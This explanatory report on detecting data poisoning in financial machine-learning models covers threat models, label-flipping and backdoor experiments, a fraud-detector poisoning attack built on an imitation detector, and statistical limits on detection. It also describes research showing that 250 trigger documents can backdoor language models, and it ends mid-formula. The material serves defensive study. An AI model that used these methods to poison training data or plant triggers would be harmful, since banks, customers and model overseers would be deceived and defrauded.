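# Detecting small manipulations of training data in financial machine learning

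## Financial training data and how it can be manipulated

Banks, funds and payment companies use machine learning to forecast prices, score borrowers and stop fraudulent payments. These models learn general patterns from past examples, called training data. Each example pairs inputs, called features (a stock's return last week, the balance of an account), with the answer the model should learn to give, called the label ("price rose", "default", "fraud"). Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker does not have to touch the model or its code, because the model learns from the altered data during training.

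Detection is hard mainly because financial datasets constantly change for legitimate reasons. Exchanges cancel erroneous trades, data vendors correct past records, and banks reclassify a payment as fraud weeks after the customer made it. A small malicious edit can look like any of these changes. A sensible search for one starts with the people and programs that could have edited the data.

### From the exchange to the model

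A fund might train a model on daily share prices to forecast whether each stock will rise the next day. Those prices come from trades on an exchange. The exchange's staff and systems record the trades, but everyone who trades also contributes to the data, since every executed order adds a price and a volume. Similarly, customers and fraudsters both generate the raw records of card payments.

Many funds then buy the prices from a vendor, which merges feeds, corrects errors and sells a tidy history. The vendor's employees can change the data. App Annie, which sold trading firms estimates of mobile app performance, told its customers that a statistical model produced the numbers. In 2021 the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that from late 2014 to mid-2018 the company had used confidential data to alter the model's output and make it more valuable to those firms. According to the CLS Blue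 Sky Blog's *Davis Polk Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Against Alternative Data Provider*, engineers made the changes by hand. They were trying to improve the estimates, so this was not poisoning, but for more than three years customers bought hand-edited estimates that were described as a model's output. Buyers may also depend on companies they have no contract with. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector*, a March 2024 report that drew on interviews with financial firms, found that vendors' own vendors supply some of the capabilities those firms use.

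Inside the fund, data engineers and their scripts clean incoming data by deleting impossible prices, filling gaps and matching ticker symbols to companies. They or the vendor also adjust for corporate actions, which are events such as share splits and dividends that move a price without a matching gain or loss to investors. When a company splits each share in two, the price halves overnight, and an unadjusted series would show a return of minus 50%. To correct this, every price before the split date is usually halved. A single factor therefore legitimately changes years of past prices, and the next split or dividend changes them again. Because a wrong factor multiplies all earlier prices by the same number, it distorts only the return across the event date and leaves every earlier return unchanged. Someone checking for changes would see thousands of altered values when comparing price levels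 but only one when comparing returns.

Researchers' code next turns prices into features and labels. In the price example, both come from the same column. Tuesday's close determines the label for Monday's forecast and then becomes one of the features for Wednesday's forecast, so anyone who can change a price can change both a label and a feature. In fraud and credit data, the labels come from people, such as investigators, collections staff and sometimes an outside labelling firm. An outside criminal normally cannot edit those labels, because the institution assigns them, but can influence which payments people dispute.

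The finished table stays in storage until training, where engineers, administrators, scheduled jobs and, lately, AI agents can change it if they have write permission. According to the Treasury report, trusted insiders are more likely than others to have direct access to AI systems. Bank insiders told Reuters that US institutions now limit AI agents to the systems and data each task needs, much as they limit human employees (*Insider*, November 2026, in German).

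Most financial models are retrained repeatedly. A fund may retrain monthly and a fraud team more often, each time on data that includes the results of the previous model's decisions. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that fraudsters can feed misleading information to systems that keep learning from new data without adequate validation. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a gradual form of this attack, in which a few malicious records per round shift a credit or fraud model's decisions while its overall accuracy looks stable, so no single retraining need look unusual.

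### What counts as poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. It uses "model poisoning" only for direct tampering with the model's parameters. Three related problems can produce similar symptoms but need different responses.

Honest error is the most common cause of bad training data. A mistyped price or a stale credit record can distort a model as badly as a malicious edit. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal commentary on AI supply chains in Nigeria, argues for distinguishing such errors from deliberate manipulation because the two require different investigations, legal analyses and repairs. A data check can show that a value is wrong or has changed, but showing that someone changed it on purpose requires access logs, a pattern across many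 edits, or a confession.

Market manipulation creates misleading data through real trades. In wash trading, one party takes both sides of a trade to give the appearance of demand. *Charting the Q1 market chaos*, by the crypto data vendor Kaiko, discusses wash trading on the crypto exchange Uniswap and a "sandwich attack", in which a trader buys just before someone else's order and sells just after it to profit from the price movement. Those trades took place, so a faithful record of them is correct. Trading to mislead a model in training would be both market manipulation and training data manipulation, and comparing the fund's data with the exchange's would still show no difference.

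In what NIST calls evasion, an attacker alters the inputs to a trained model to cause errors without changing the model itself. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) studied news headlines with hidden content that human readers cannot see but that a language model processes when it assesses sentiment for a trading system. If a fund archives such a headline and later retrains on the archive, the evasion attack also becomes a manipulation of the training data.

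### Labels, features, records and backdoors

The simplest manipulation changes only a record's label. In a file of past loans, for example, an attacker could mark borrowers who defaulted as having repaid. If the attacker relabels enough borrowers with a similar profile, as Zeng and colleagues describe, the lender's model starts approving high-risk loans.

Changed features are harder to catch by reading records, because the labels stay correct. Suppose someone raises the recorded balances of a group of borrowers who later defaulted. Every outcome in the file is still correct, but the model underestimates how much a healthy balance protects against default. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning when the attacker has no control over the labels. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a loan model that starts rejecting a disproportionate number of applicants from certain regions while appearing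 to operate normally.

An attacker may also insert whole records, such as invented card payments that resemble a known fraud but are labelled "legitimate". A real payment should have matching entries in the bank's ledger and the card network's files, so an invented one leaves a discrepancy outside the training data, which a changed label may not. Deleting records is also a form of manipulation, although NIST's wording mentions only inserting and modifying. For example, removing failed companies from a price history makes shares look safer than they were, even though the remaining values are all correct.

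A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, some training payments might share an unusual combination of amount and merchant type, and all be labelled "legitimate". The model may learn to pass any payment with that combination while scoring all other payments as accurately as before. An ordinary accuracy test will then miss the backdoor, because the test data hardly ever contains the trigger. The term applies however the training data was edited, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places most backdoors among attacks that alter inputs and labels together or fabricate samples.

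NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's later inputs. This requirement protects some businesses more than others. Any cardholder can easily control some of a payment model's inputs by choosing an amount and a merchant, but planting a pattern in the price of a large stock requires moving the market or gaining access to the price feed.

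### What "minor" can mean

A manipulation can be small because it touches few records. Changing 100 labels in a million payments affects only 0.01% of the records, though each changed label is reversed. The number of changed records may also matter more than their percentage. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and The Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes, regardless of the percentage of the training data they made up. This result may not hold for models of prices or loans.

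A manipulation can also be small because each change is slight. Adding 0.01 percentage points to every daily return of one stock makes no single value look different, but over 250 trading days the additions total 2.5 percentage points, enough to make a mediocre stock look decent. The hardest manipulations to detect make slight changes to a few well-chosen records. A claim that a check "detects small manipulations" means little without the number of records changed and the size of the changes.

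### Two kinds of check

Anomaly detection flags data that is improbable under a description of normal data. It needs only the dataset and that description, and it can catch a misplaced decimal point or a burst of identical payments, whoever caused them. It is much less effective when the false value is plausible. Zhao and colleagues point out that attackers craft poisoned samples to blend in with benign ones and get past such tests.

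Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has been done to it since. A provenance check compares the current data with what the source sent, ideally using a snapshot, which is a dated, unaltered copy from the day the data arrived. If the true return on some day was 0.4% and the training file has 0.5%, almost no anomaly test would flag the error, but a comparison with the snapshot would reveal it, even if the difference were a thousand times smaller. The comparison can't reveal a false value that came from the vendor, because the snapshot contains the same value. Vendors also revise historical data for legitimate reasons, so someone has to explain any differences between copies from two dates.

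### Why a false return is hard to see

Anomaly detection depends on an accurate description of normal data, and returns are hard to describe, partly because they are mostly noise. If a share index gains about 8% a year and its daily returns have a standard deviation of about 1%, its average gain is roughly 0.03% a day, a thirtieth of the ordinary daily variation. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it takes about (2 × 1 / 0.03)², or some 4,400 trading days (nearly eighteen years), before that average is two standard errors above zero. A model that forecasts returns has to detect signals of about this size, and an edit of the same size is just as hard to detect.

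Extreme values are also far more common than a bell curve implies, a property called heavy tails. Under a bell curve, a return five standard deviations from the average should occur about once in 1.7 million trading days, or once in 7,000 years. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell by about 20% on 19 October 1987 and moved by more than 5% on over a dozen days in the last four months of 2008. A test that treats every return five standard deviations from the average as suspect will flag real crises, which are the most important days to keep in a risk model's training data.

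Large moves tend to cluster, as they did in 2008. After a big change in either direction, further big changes are more likely than usual, so whether a return looks odd depends on its date. A false 2% return is a move of four standard deviations in a calm period when the daily standard deviation is 0.5%, but less than one in a turbulent period when it is 3%, so a fixed threshold can't work well in both.

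Fraud is rare and can take weeks to confirm, and a loan may take years to default. Labels in payment and loan records therefore keep changing for legitimate reasons long after the event, so a changed label alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

### The record of real incidents

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning the training data of a financial firm's model. The closest thing to a claim is in a June 2026 Atlantic Council commentary, *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, which says that in March 2025 several Western institutions detected unusual trading events "suggesting" poisoning attacks. This claim should be given very little weight because the commentary names no institution, offers no evidence and says the details remain confidential, and nobody has publicly corroborated it. The events it describes, altered inputs and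 market signals that distorted predictions, would also fit evasion or ordinary market manipulation equally well.

A better-documented case concerns model parameters. In September 2025 the SEC alleged in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, a former modeler at the investment firm Two Sigma, secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC alleges that this caused at least $165 million in harm to clients, which the firm later repaid. In the parallel criminal case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Wu covertly changed parameters after the models had been approved and released, to raise his own pay. Nobody alleges that he altered training data. But if the allegations are right, an insider altered live trading models for almost two years at a firm that specialises in them,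 and there is no obvious reason why edits to a training table would be detected sooner.

Outside finance, PromptRiskDB lists a 2020 poisoning of the malware-sharing service VirusTotal as a real incident. PromptRiskDB reproduces entries from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue is small, with only 31 studies accepted since 2020 by the count of the security company Trend Micro when it submitted its own case. In the same research, Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed registries of packaged software, 70% of which allowed outsiders to write to them. Trend Micro sells protection against such exposure, but the figures do suggest that attackers don't lack opportunities.

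A lack of reported incidents is evidence that few have occurred only to the extent that incidents would be reported. A poisoned trading model loses money, but so do many models trained on clean data, so the firm is likely to blame a changed market and retrain, possibly overwriting the evidence. A firm that does find tampering has commercial reasons not to disclose it. If, for illustration, victims noticed one incident in ten and one in ten of those became public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of fifty incidents would become public.

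The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that outsiders rarely manipulate training data, since they usually have easier ways to steal. Most firms in the Treasury's 2024 interviews said that successful real-world attacks had so far relied mainly on social engineering and identity spoofing. The report cites an employee in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to fraudsters posing as the company's chief financial officer. Slowly corrupting a fraud model would be a less direct way to steal that much. Manipulating the data may make more sense for an insider, who already has write access and whose bonus may depend on how the model appears to perform.

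## How small a change can do damage

A check can only protect against manipulations that someone has described. A checker who is warned only that a dataset "might be poisoned" does not know whether to look for one false dividend adjustment or fifty thousand flipped fraud labels. A useful description includes who could alter the data, which fields they could reach, how many records they could change before someone noticed, and what they would gain.

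### What an attacker could reach and gain

Suppose a model reads a stock's last 30 daily prices and predicts whether the price will be higher in two weeks. A vendor's employee, or a data engineer or researcher at the fund, could change stored prices or the factors that adjust them for splits. They would not need many edits, because each closing price is an input to 30 training examples and helps determine the label of one more. Changing the labels directly would be easier to detect, since anyone can recompute them from the prices. An insider's most likely gain is a better backtest, the simulated past performance on which a bonus may depend. To profit, an outsider would have to know how the altered model will trade, then buy the stock before the fund does. If the fund's order then raised the price by 0.2%, an outsider holding $5 million of the stock would make $10,000, a small reward for committing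 a crime unless the manipulation works repeatedly.

Fraudsters add to a bank's records with every payment, choosing its amount, time and recipient, though they can't edit existing records. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it, the bank stores it as legitimate and later trains its fraud model on it. The number of accounts a fraudster controls limits how many such payments they can make, so dozens or hundreds are more realistic than many thousands. An investigator at the bank could do similar damage, perhaps for a bribe, by closing real frauds as false alarms.

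In lending and insurance, brokers and branch staff type in many of the features, such as income, occupation and address. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study by staff of the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, points out that altering one branch's data could be enough for an attack. It also describes a motive for brokers, who sell more contracts and earn larger bonuses when their customers get cheaper premiums. A broker paid for each approved loan has the same incentive. Brokers can falsify only the records they handle, so someone who handled 0.5% of a lender's 200,000 past loans could falsify at most 1,000 of them. They could probably change only the application details, because the repayment labels come from the lender's payment ledger and a false label would not match it.

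### Flipped labels in trading and insurance data

*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a neural network that issued "buy" or "sell" signals for Google shares. The network learned from data for 2006 to 2014 and used 30 days of price changes to predict the price 14 days ahead. The researchers trained a clean model, calculated the simulated trading profit for each training example, and swapped the labels of the least profitable 10% (about 200 labels). Retraining on the altered data turned a simulated profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915, while accuracy fell only slightly.

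The result comes from one stock, Google, and retraining alone also changed the model a lot. The network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 2.65 on clean data to 5.8 on poisoned data. But in the same paper's other experiments, a model trained on clean data had a loss of 4.95, and Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference to random starting weights. Some of the lost profit may therefore be due to those weights rather than the poisoning. Zeng and colleagues write that the experiment also covered futures and that it increased losses by more than 130%, but the original paper uses only Google's share price and reports that profit fell by 133%.

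*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests a fraud model after randomly flipping labels in a file of one million insurance claims. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The paper reports that flipping 5% of labels reduced recall, the share of frauds the model catches, from 88% to 47%, and the share of its fraud alerts that were correct from 79% to 38%. The share of honest claims it flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

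These figures are inconsistent. The clean model's results imply that about 2% of the claims were fraudulent, but the reported accuracy of 74.5% after poisoning would require about 45%. At 2%, a model that missed half the frauds and flagged 2.8% of honest claims would still be about 96% accurate. The size of the change is also unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as flipping 5% of fraud labels and in another as flipping 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels. With 2% fraud, the first would change 1,000 labels and the second 50,000, including 49,000 honest claims relabelled as fraud, more than twice the number of real frauds.

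The paper's workflow also lists the label flipping before the step that separates the test data. If the team worked in that order, some of the test labels were wrong too, and part of the drop is measurement error. Zeng and colleagues repeat the fall from 88% to 47% without these caveats, but it is a poor guide to what flipping 5% of the labels would do to a real fraud model.

### Frauds that become training data

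*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, 2023) studies an attacker who cannot change the labels. The data are about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, nearly all genuine, with about 1% frauds added, most of them synthetic. The simulated attacker controls thirty customers' online banking, watches how they spend, and builds an imitation of the bank's fraud detector. The attacker then sends only payments that the imitation scores as harmless. When the real detector also passes a payment, the bank labels it legitimate and includes it when it next retrains the detector, after one or two weeks. The attacker gradually raises the amounts.

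Without knowledge of the bank's detector, this attacker stole between about €42,000 and €350,000 over two months, depending on the type of detector and the attacker's greed. With full knowledge of it, the total reached €1 million in one case. On the most plausible reading of the study's units, the payments the detector missed in the no-knowledge attacks were only 0.01% to 0.02% of the dataset, or roughly 55 to 115 payments.

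A payment that passes can help the attacker in two ways. Retraining on it makes the model more likely to accept similar payments, and it enters the customer's history. Many of the detectors' features compare a payment with that customer's past ones, so a second transfer to the same account no longer looks new, even before any retraining. None of the study's four experiments repeats the attack on a detector that never retrains, so we can't tell how much of the theft was due to poisoning and how much to payments that would have passed anyway. The study also assumes that only the detector can stop the fraud. But €350,000 stolen from thirty people is an average of more than €11,000 each, and some of them would surely complain within two months.

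Paladini and colleagues also tried two anomaly detection methods for removing poisoned payments before training, but neither helped consistently. In tests where the attacker had limited knowledge, the change in average theft ranged from a 32% decrease to a 46% increase. They had expected this, because the attacker designs the payments to resemble the victim's own. Training the detector on correctly labelled simulated frauds of the same kind worked much better and reduced the theft in nearly every test, but the detectors also flagged 13% to 83% more honest payments.

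### Added records and backdoors

Kühlem and colleagues added invented records to two public insurance datasets and got opposite results. In the first experiment, models trained on about 11,000 records predicted the size of health insurance claims. Adding one record with a low claim halved the prediction for a person with exactly the same details. Adding a few more also lowered predictions for people who matched the added records only on some details, such as disease, city and job. The models' overall error did not noticeably change.

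Models trained on about 12,300 claims to detect car insurance fraud were much harder to mislead. An attacker usually had to add at least 200 identical records to get a chosen claim past them, and that many duplicates would be easy to spot. When the team varied the other details to avoid duplicates, even 1,000 added records failed against the decision-tree model. One reason is that the fraud models flagged nearly half of all claims, so the attacker had to change a claim's score by a large amount. Another may be that the neural network for car fraud had only 701 adjustable parameters, while the one for health claims had 52,291, enough to memorise individual records. The most successful attack on the car data used a misspelled make, "Mecedes", that occurred only three times in the training set.

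Transaction histories offer more places to hide a trigger. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues (2023) used three open datasets of bank customers' purchases, with each purchase recorded as a merchant category code. They added a rare code or a pair of codes to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed the labels of those histories. Many of the resulting models gave the wrong answer when the trigger was present and kept roughly their normal accuracy when it was absent, but in some runs the backdoor did not work.

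Their models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. None was built to detect fraud, and the clean versions were right only 55% to 64% of the time on data where guessing would score 50%. The best-hidden backdoors also required the attacker to alter or replace the trained model, which takes more access than editing a table of transactions.

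In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) trained linear models on records from the lending platform Lending Club to predict a loan's interest rate, not whether the borrower would default. They added false records that made up between 4% and 20% of the training data, with values chosen to increase the model's error on loans in general. The experiments used 1,400 loans, a third of them for training, so the team added only about 20 to 120 records.

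Poisoning did less damage on the loan data than on the other data Jagielski and colleagues tried. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the strongest of five attack variants on one linear method produced a mean squared error of 0.038, with interest rates scaled from 0 to 1. A similar attack on house prices produced an error of 0.369. They suggest that false records do the most harm when genuine ones lie close to a straight line, because the false ones can then lie far from it. The loan data fitted a line poorly even before poisoning. The paper also reports a 155.7-fold increase in error, but this is the largest increase across all its models and datasets, and the paper does not attribute it to the loan data.

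### Why chosen changes do more than random ones

Random label errors leave much of the pattern in the data intact. Suppose borrowers with certain features default with probability *p*, and someone flips a random share *r* of all labels. The recorded default rate for those borrowers becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*).

If 5% of labels are flipped at random, a true rate of 10% becomes 14%, 30% becomes 32% and 60% becomes 59%. The rates move closer together but stay in the same order, so a model with plenty of data can still rank borrowers correctly. With little data, random flips do more harm because they don't average out. This is another reason to doubt that random flips alone halved the recall of a model trained on a million claims.

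Concentrating the changes on one group is far more effective than scattering them at random. For example, a lender might have 100,000 past loans and reject any group whose predicted default rate is above 10%. One type of borrower took out 1,000 of the loans and defaulted on 200. If an attacker relabels 120 of those defaults as repaid, which changes 0.12% of all the labels, the group's recorded default rate falls from 20% to 8%, and a model that can distinguish the group will start to approve it. If the 120 changes were scattered at random, only about one would fall in the group.

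The smaller the group, the fewer changes it takes to do damage, which helps explain the single health insurance record and the misspelled Mercedes. If the clean data contains only three relevant records, forty false ones easily outweigh them. In linear models, the size of each error also matters. These models minimise squared error, so a record ten units from the line counts a hundred times as much in training as a record one unit away.

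Gallagher and colleagues used profit to choose which labels to flip, so they attacked the examples where the most money was at stake. But they don't report a comparison with flipping a random 10%, so their experiment doesn't measure how much choosing by profit added to the damage.

### Why average accuracy can stay level

A model's accuracy can fall by no more than the share of test cases on which its answer changes. In the lending example, the model's decision changes from reject to approve for 1% of applicants, so its accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. Rejecting these applicants counts as predicting that they will default, which is wrong for the 80% who repay, while approving them is wrong only for the 20% who don't. Accuracy would therefore rise by 0.6 percentage points, even though the lender would be making the loans it wanted to avoid.

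Accuracy also doesn't measure how much each mistake costs. A trading model that is wrong about a 10% fall loses far more than one that is wrong about a 0.1% fall, but each counts as one error. Gallagher and colleagues give this as a likely reason why profit collapsed in their simulation while accuracy barely moved.

Comparing an old and a new model decision by decision can reveal changes that don't show up in average accuracy. In one of the tests by Kovtun and colleagues, a poisoned model and a clean one gave the same answer for only 62% of customers, although poisoning generally did little harm to accuracy. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some customers, so a firm needs to know how much its clean models normally disagree before it treats a result like this as a warning.

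Average accuracy may also change little for several rounds of retraining and then drop sharply. Zeng and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, in which an attacker added a few malicious records before each retraining. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data was synthetic and had only two dimensions, so these results are a poor guide to how many rounds an attack on a bank's model would take.

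### Language models that read filings and news

Funds also use language models to extract sentiment or facts from company filings and news. The joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and The Alan Turing Institute matters most for these models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents did not reliably have this effect. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

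A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase hardly ever appeared in the clean text, so adding more clean text did not contradict what the model had learned about it. This is a risk for anyone who trains on text from the open web, where publishing 250 pages costs very little. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether so few documents could teach a model to classify one company's poor results as good news, and they left open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more complicated behaviour.

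As with language models, a tiny percentage of poisoned data does not guarantee that a small model of loans or payments is safe, but the number 250 has no special meaning for these smaller models. A trigger in a table usually has to use ordinary values, such as an amount, a city or a merchant type, and genuine records with the same values may contradict the false ones. The number of records an attacker needs therefore depends on how many genuine records share those values. Kühlem and colleagues needed one record in one dataset, but failed with 1,000 in another of similar size.

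### How realistic the experiments are

Percentages make these experiments hard to compare, because the datasets range from a few hundred training records to a million. The counts below are approximate, and several were calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Experiment | Records altered or added | Share of the data | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlem and colleagues, health claims | 1 | 0.009% | Ability to add a complete record |
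| Paladini and colleagues, no knowledge of the detector | 55–115 | 0.01–0.02% | Control of thirty accounts and a dataset of real bank transfers |
| Jagielski and colleagues, loans | 20–120 | 4–20% | Free choice of every value in the added records |
| Gallagher and colleagues, Google shares | 200 | 10% | The training data and a trained model |
| Kühlem and colleagues, car insurance fraud | 200 or more | 1.6% or more | Ability to add many complete records |
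| Kure and colleagues, insurance fraud | 1,000 or 50,000 | 0.1% or 5% | Write access to the labels |
| Kovtun and colleagues, marital status | Tens of thousands | 10% | Write access to histories and labels |

Changing 5% or 10% of the labels in a large file is a substantial manipulation. If 2% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, flipping 5% of all labels at random raises the recorded fraud rate to 6.8%, which anyone who looks at the monthly totals would notice. In a small file, the same percentage may be only a few dozen records, which one person could change in an afternoon, but it is also practical for a firm to check a small file against its original documents.

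Most of the experiments also make assumptions that strongly favor the attacker. Gallagher and colleagues assume access to the model's internals. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker would struggle to obtain the bank data needed to build the imitation detector. Kühlem and colleagues note that routine checks for duplicates could remove their repeated records, and that an attacker who doesn't know how the insurer prepares its data may choose a feature that the insurer later drops. The attacker must also be able to submit a real case that matches the pattern, and people can't freely change their age or city. Kühlem and colleagues judge the risk from outsiders to be fairly low in the settings they studied, but say that insiders with access to the models and training data could carry out any of these attacks comparatively easily.

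Results from public datasets may overstate or understate the damage a small change could do at a large bank. A large bank has more genuine records to dilute false ones, and staff who investigate odd cases. But it also has more rare combinations of values, more people with write access, and a steady flow of corrections that can hide an edit. A sensible opponent to plan for is an insider or business partner who can change between one and a few hundred well-chosen records. Catching errors when 5% of labels are flipped at random does not show that a check would catch those changes.

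## Calculating the smallest change a statistical test can detect

Noise limits how small a change a statistical test can detect, and a checker can calculate that limit before running the test. Two measures describe a test's reliability. Its false alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags, and its power is the probability that it flags a manipulation of a given size. A test can always improve one measure by worsening the other, so both are needed to judge it.

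### A constant shift in one stock

Suppose someone adds the same small amount *d* to every daily return of one stock, perhaps to make a backtest look better. An analyst checking the data knows what the average return should be and wants to test whether the recorded average is too high. The average varies by chance even without tampering. If daily returns are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard deviation of the average of *n* returns, called its standard error, is *s*/√*n*.

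The checker raises an alarm when the average is more than *z*<sub>α</sub> standard errors too high. For a false alarm rate of 5%, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, because a normally distributed average lands that far above its expected value only 5% of the time. The manipulation moves the centre of the distribution up by *d*. For a power of 80%, the new centre has to lie *z*<sub>β</sub> = 0.842 standard errors above the alarm line, because a normal variable lands further than that below its centre 20% of the time. The smallest detectable shift is therefore

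*d* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) *s* / √*n*,

and solving for the number of days gives

*n* = ((*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) *s* / *d*)².

NIST's statistics handbook applies this formula to a shift of one full standard deviation. With a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, the formula gives (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.6, so nine observations are enough.

Shifts in share prices are much smaller than that relative to the noise. For a stock with a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) of 1%, a shift of one basis point, or 0.01%, is a hundredth of the volatility. Detecting it with 5% false alarms and 80% power takes *n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 100², or about 61,800 trading days.

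| Shift per day | Return added per year | Trading days needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | 2.5% | 61,800 | 245 |
| 2 basis points | 5.0% | 15,500 | 61 |
| 5 basis points | 12.6% | 2,470 | 10 |
| 10 basis points | 25.2% | 620 | 2.5 |

With ten years of data, the test can just about detect a manipulation that adds 12.6% a year, which is more than a share index usually gains. Detecting a shift of one basis point a day would require prices going back to 1781. Minute-by-minute returns don't help, because the shift and the variance in each interval shrink in the same proportion. For this stock, the smallest detectable shift depends only on the number of years of data, and is about 39.5% a year divided by the square root of that number.

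Even these figures are optimistic, because nobody knows what a stock's average return should be. If the checker estimates it from an equally long clean period, both periods have to be twice as long as the formula says. Detecting a shift of five basis points then takes almost 20 years each of suspect and clean data, and the company's true average return may well have changed over that time.

The checker also may not know which stock to suspect. Testing 500 clean stocks at a 5% false alarm rate produces about 25 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the rate for each stock has to fall to 0.01%, which raises *z*<sub>α</sub> to 3.72. Detecting five basis points then takes 33 years of data instead of ten.

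### A few false returns among a million

An attacker may prefer to change only a few chosen returns. Suppose a fund has daily returns for 500 stocks over ten years (2,520 trading days), or 1.26 million values. Someone has altered 126 of them, or one in 10,000. The checker divides each return by the stock's volatility and flags every value more than three standard deviations from the average.

If clean returns follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them lie that far out, so the rule flags about 3,400 clean values. Precision is the share of flagged values that were altered. Even if the rule caught all 126 altered values, its precision would be 126 / (126 + 3,400), or 3.6%, and an investigator would have to check about 28 flagged values, on average, to find one that was altered.

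The rule would not catch every altered value. If the attacker raises a return by three standard deviations, the result exceeds the threshold only about half the time, because the original return was as likely to be below average as above it. The rule then catches 63 altered values, and its precision falls to 1.8%. If the attacker raises returns by two standard deviations, the rule catches about 20, and its precision is 0.6%.

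A stricter threshold improves precision but misses more altered values. At four standard deviations, the rule flags 80 clean values and catches 20 of the 126 returns that the attacker raised by three standard deviations. At five, it flags about one clean value and catches three altered ones. Precision is hard to achieve because altered values are so rare. When one value in 10,000 is false, a rule that catches every false value still needs a false alarm rate of 0.01% for half of its flags to be right.

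### How heavy tails add false alarms

Because real returns have heavy tails, a fixed threshold flags even more clean values. LeBaron (2008) found tail exponents reliably near 3 in the daily returns of a small set of individual stocks from 1926 to 2004. With an exponent of 3, the probability of a return larger than *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*³, so doubling *x* makes such returns about eight times rarer. Under a normal distribution, returns beyond six standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than those beyond three. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds that daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 are also consistent with an exponent of 3.

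Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom has tails of this kind, so it gives a rough idea of how many clean values a threshold would flag in real data.

Dividing each return by the volatility at the time, instead of by a long-run average, removes some of the extremes but not all. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) quotes a well-known list of regularities in market data, one of which is that tails become lighter after this correction but remain heavy. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) found the same when it applied a standard volatility model to its data. The table represents corrected returns with a *t*-distribution with five degrees of freedom, chosen only as an illustration.

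| Threshold | Clean values flagged, normal noise | Clean values flagged, *t* with five degrees of freedom | Clean values flagged, *t* with three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3,400 | 14,800 | 17,400 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 | 1,700 | 4,100 |
| 10 standard deviations | 0 | 60 | 530 |

At three standard deviations, precision is now below 1% even if the rule catches every altered value. A stricter threshold also helps much less than it did under normal noise. With three degrees of freedom, the checker would have to raise the threshold to about 16 standard deviations to flag at most 126 clean values, which is the number of altered values. For a stock with 1% volatility, the rule would then miss every false return smaller than 16%.

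Heavy tails don't weaken every test, though. To detect a constant shift in all of a stock's returns, the checker can use an average that gives extreme days less weight. If returns follow the *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best such test needs only half as many days as the formula above. Detecting a shift of one basis point would still take more than 120 years of data.

### Detecting that something is wrong without finding it

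So far the checker has tried to find the false values one by one. Establishing only that the file contains some is easier. Testing the simple average won't work, because 126 false values barely change the average of 1.26 million. Each would have to be off by 22 standard deviations for the test to detect them with 80% power.

A better approach is to count large values and compare the count with what clean data should produce. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes such a test and the limit on what any test can detect. The limit, which builds on earlier results by Yuri Ingster, depends on how rare the altered values are and how far the attacker has shifted them.

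Let *N* be the number of values. Write the altered fraction as *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>, so that a larger *b* means rarer changes, and write the shift in standard deviations as √(2*r* ln *N*), so that a larger *r* means bigger ones. The detection boundary is

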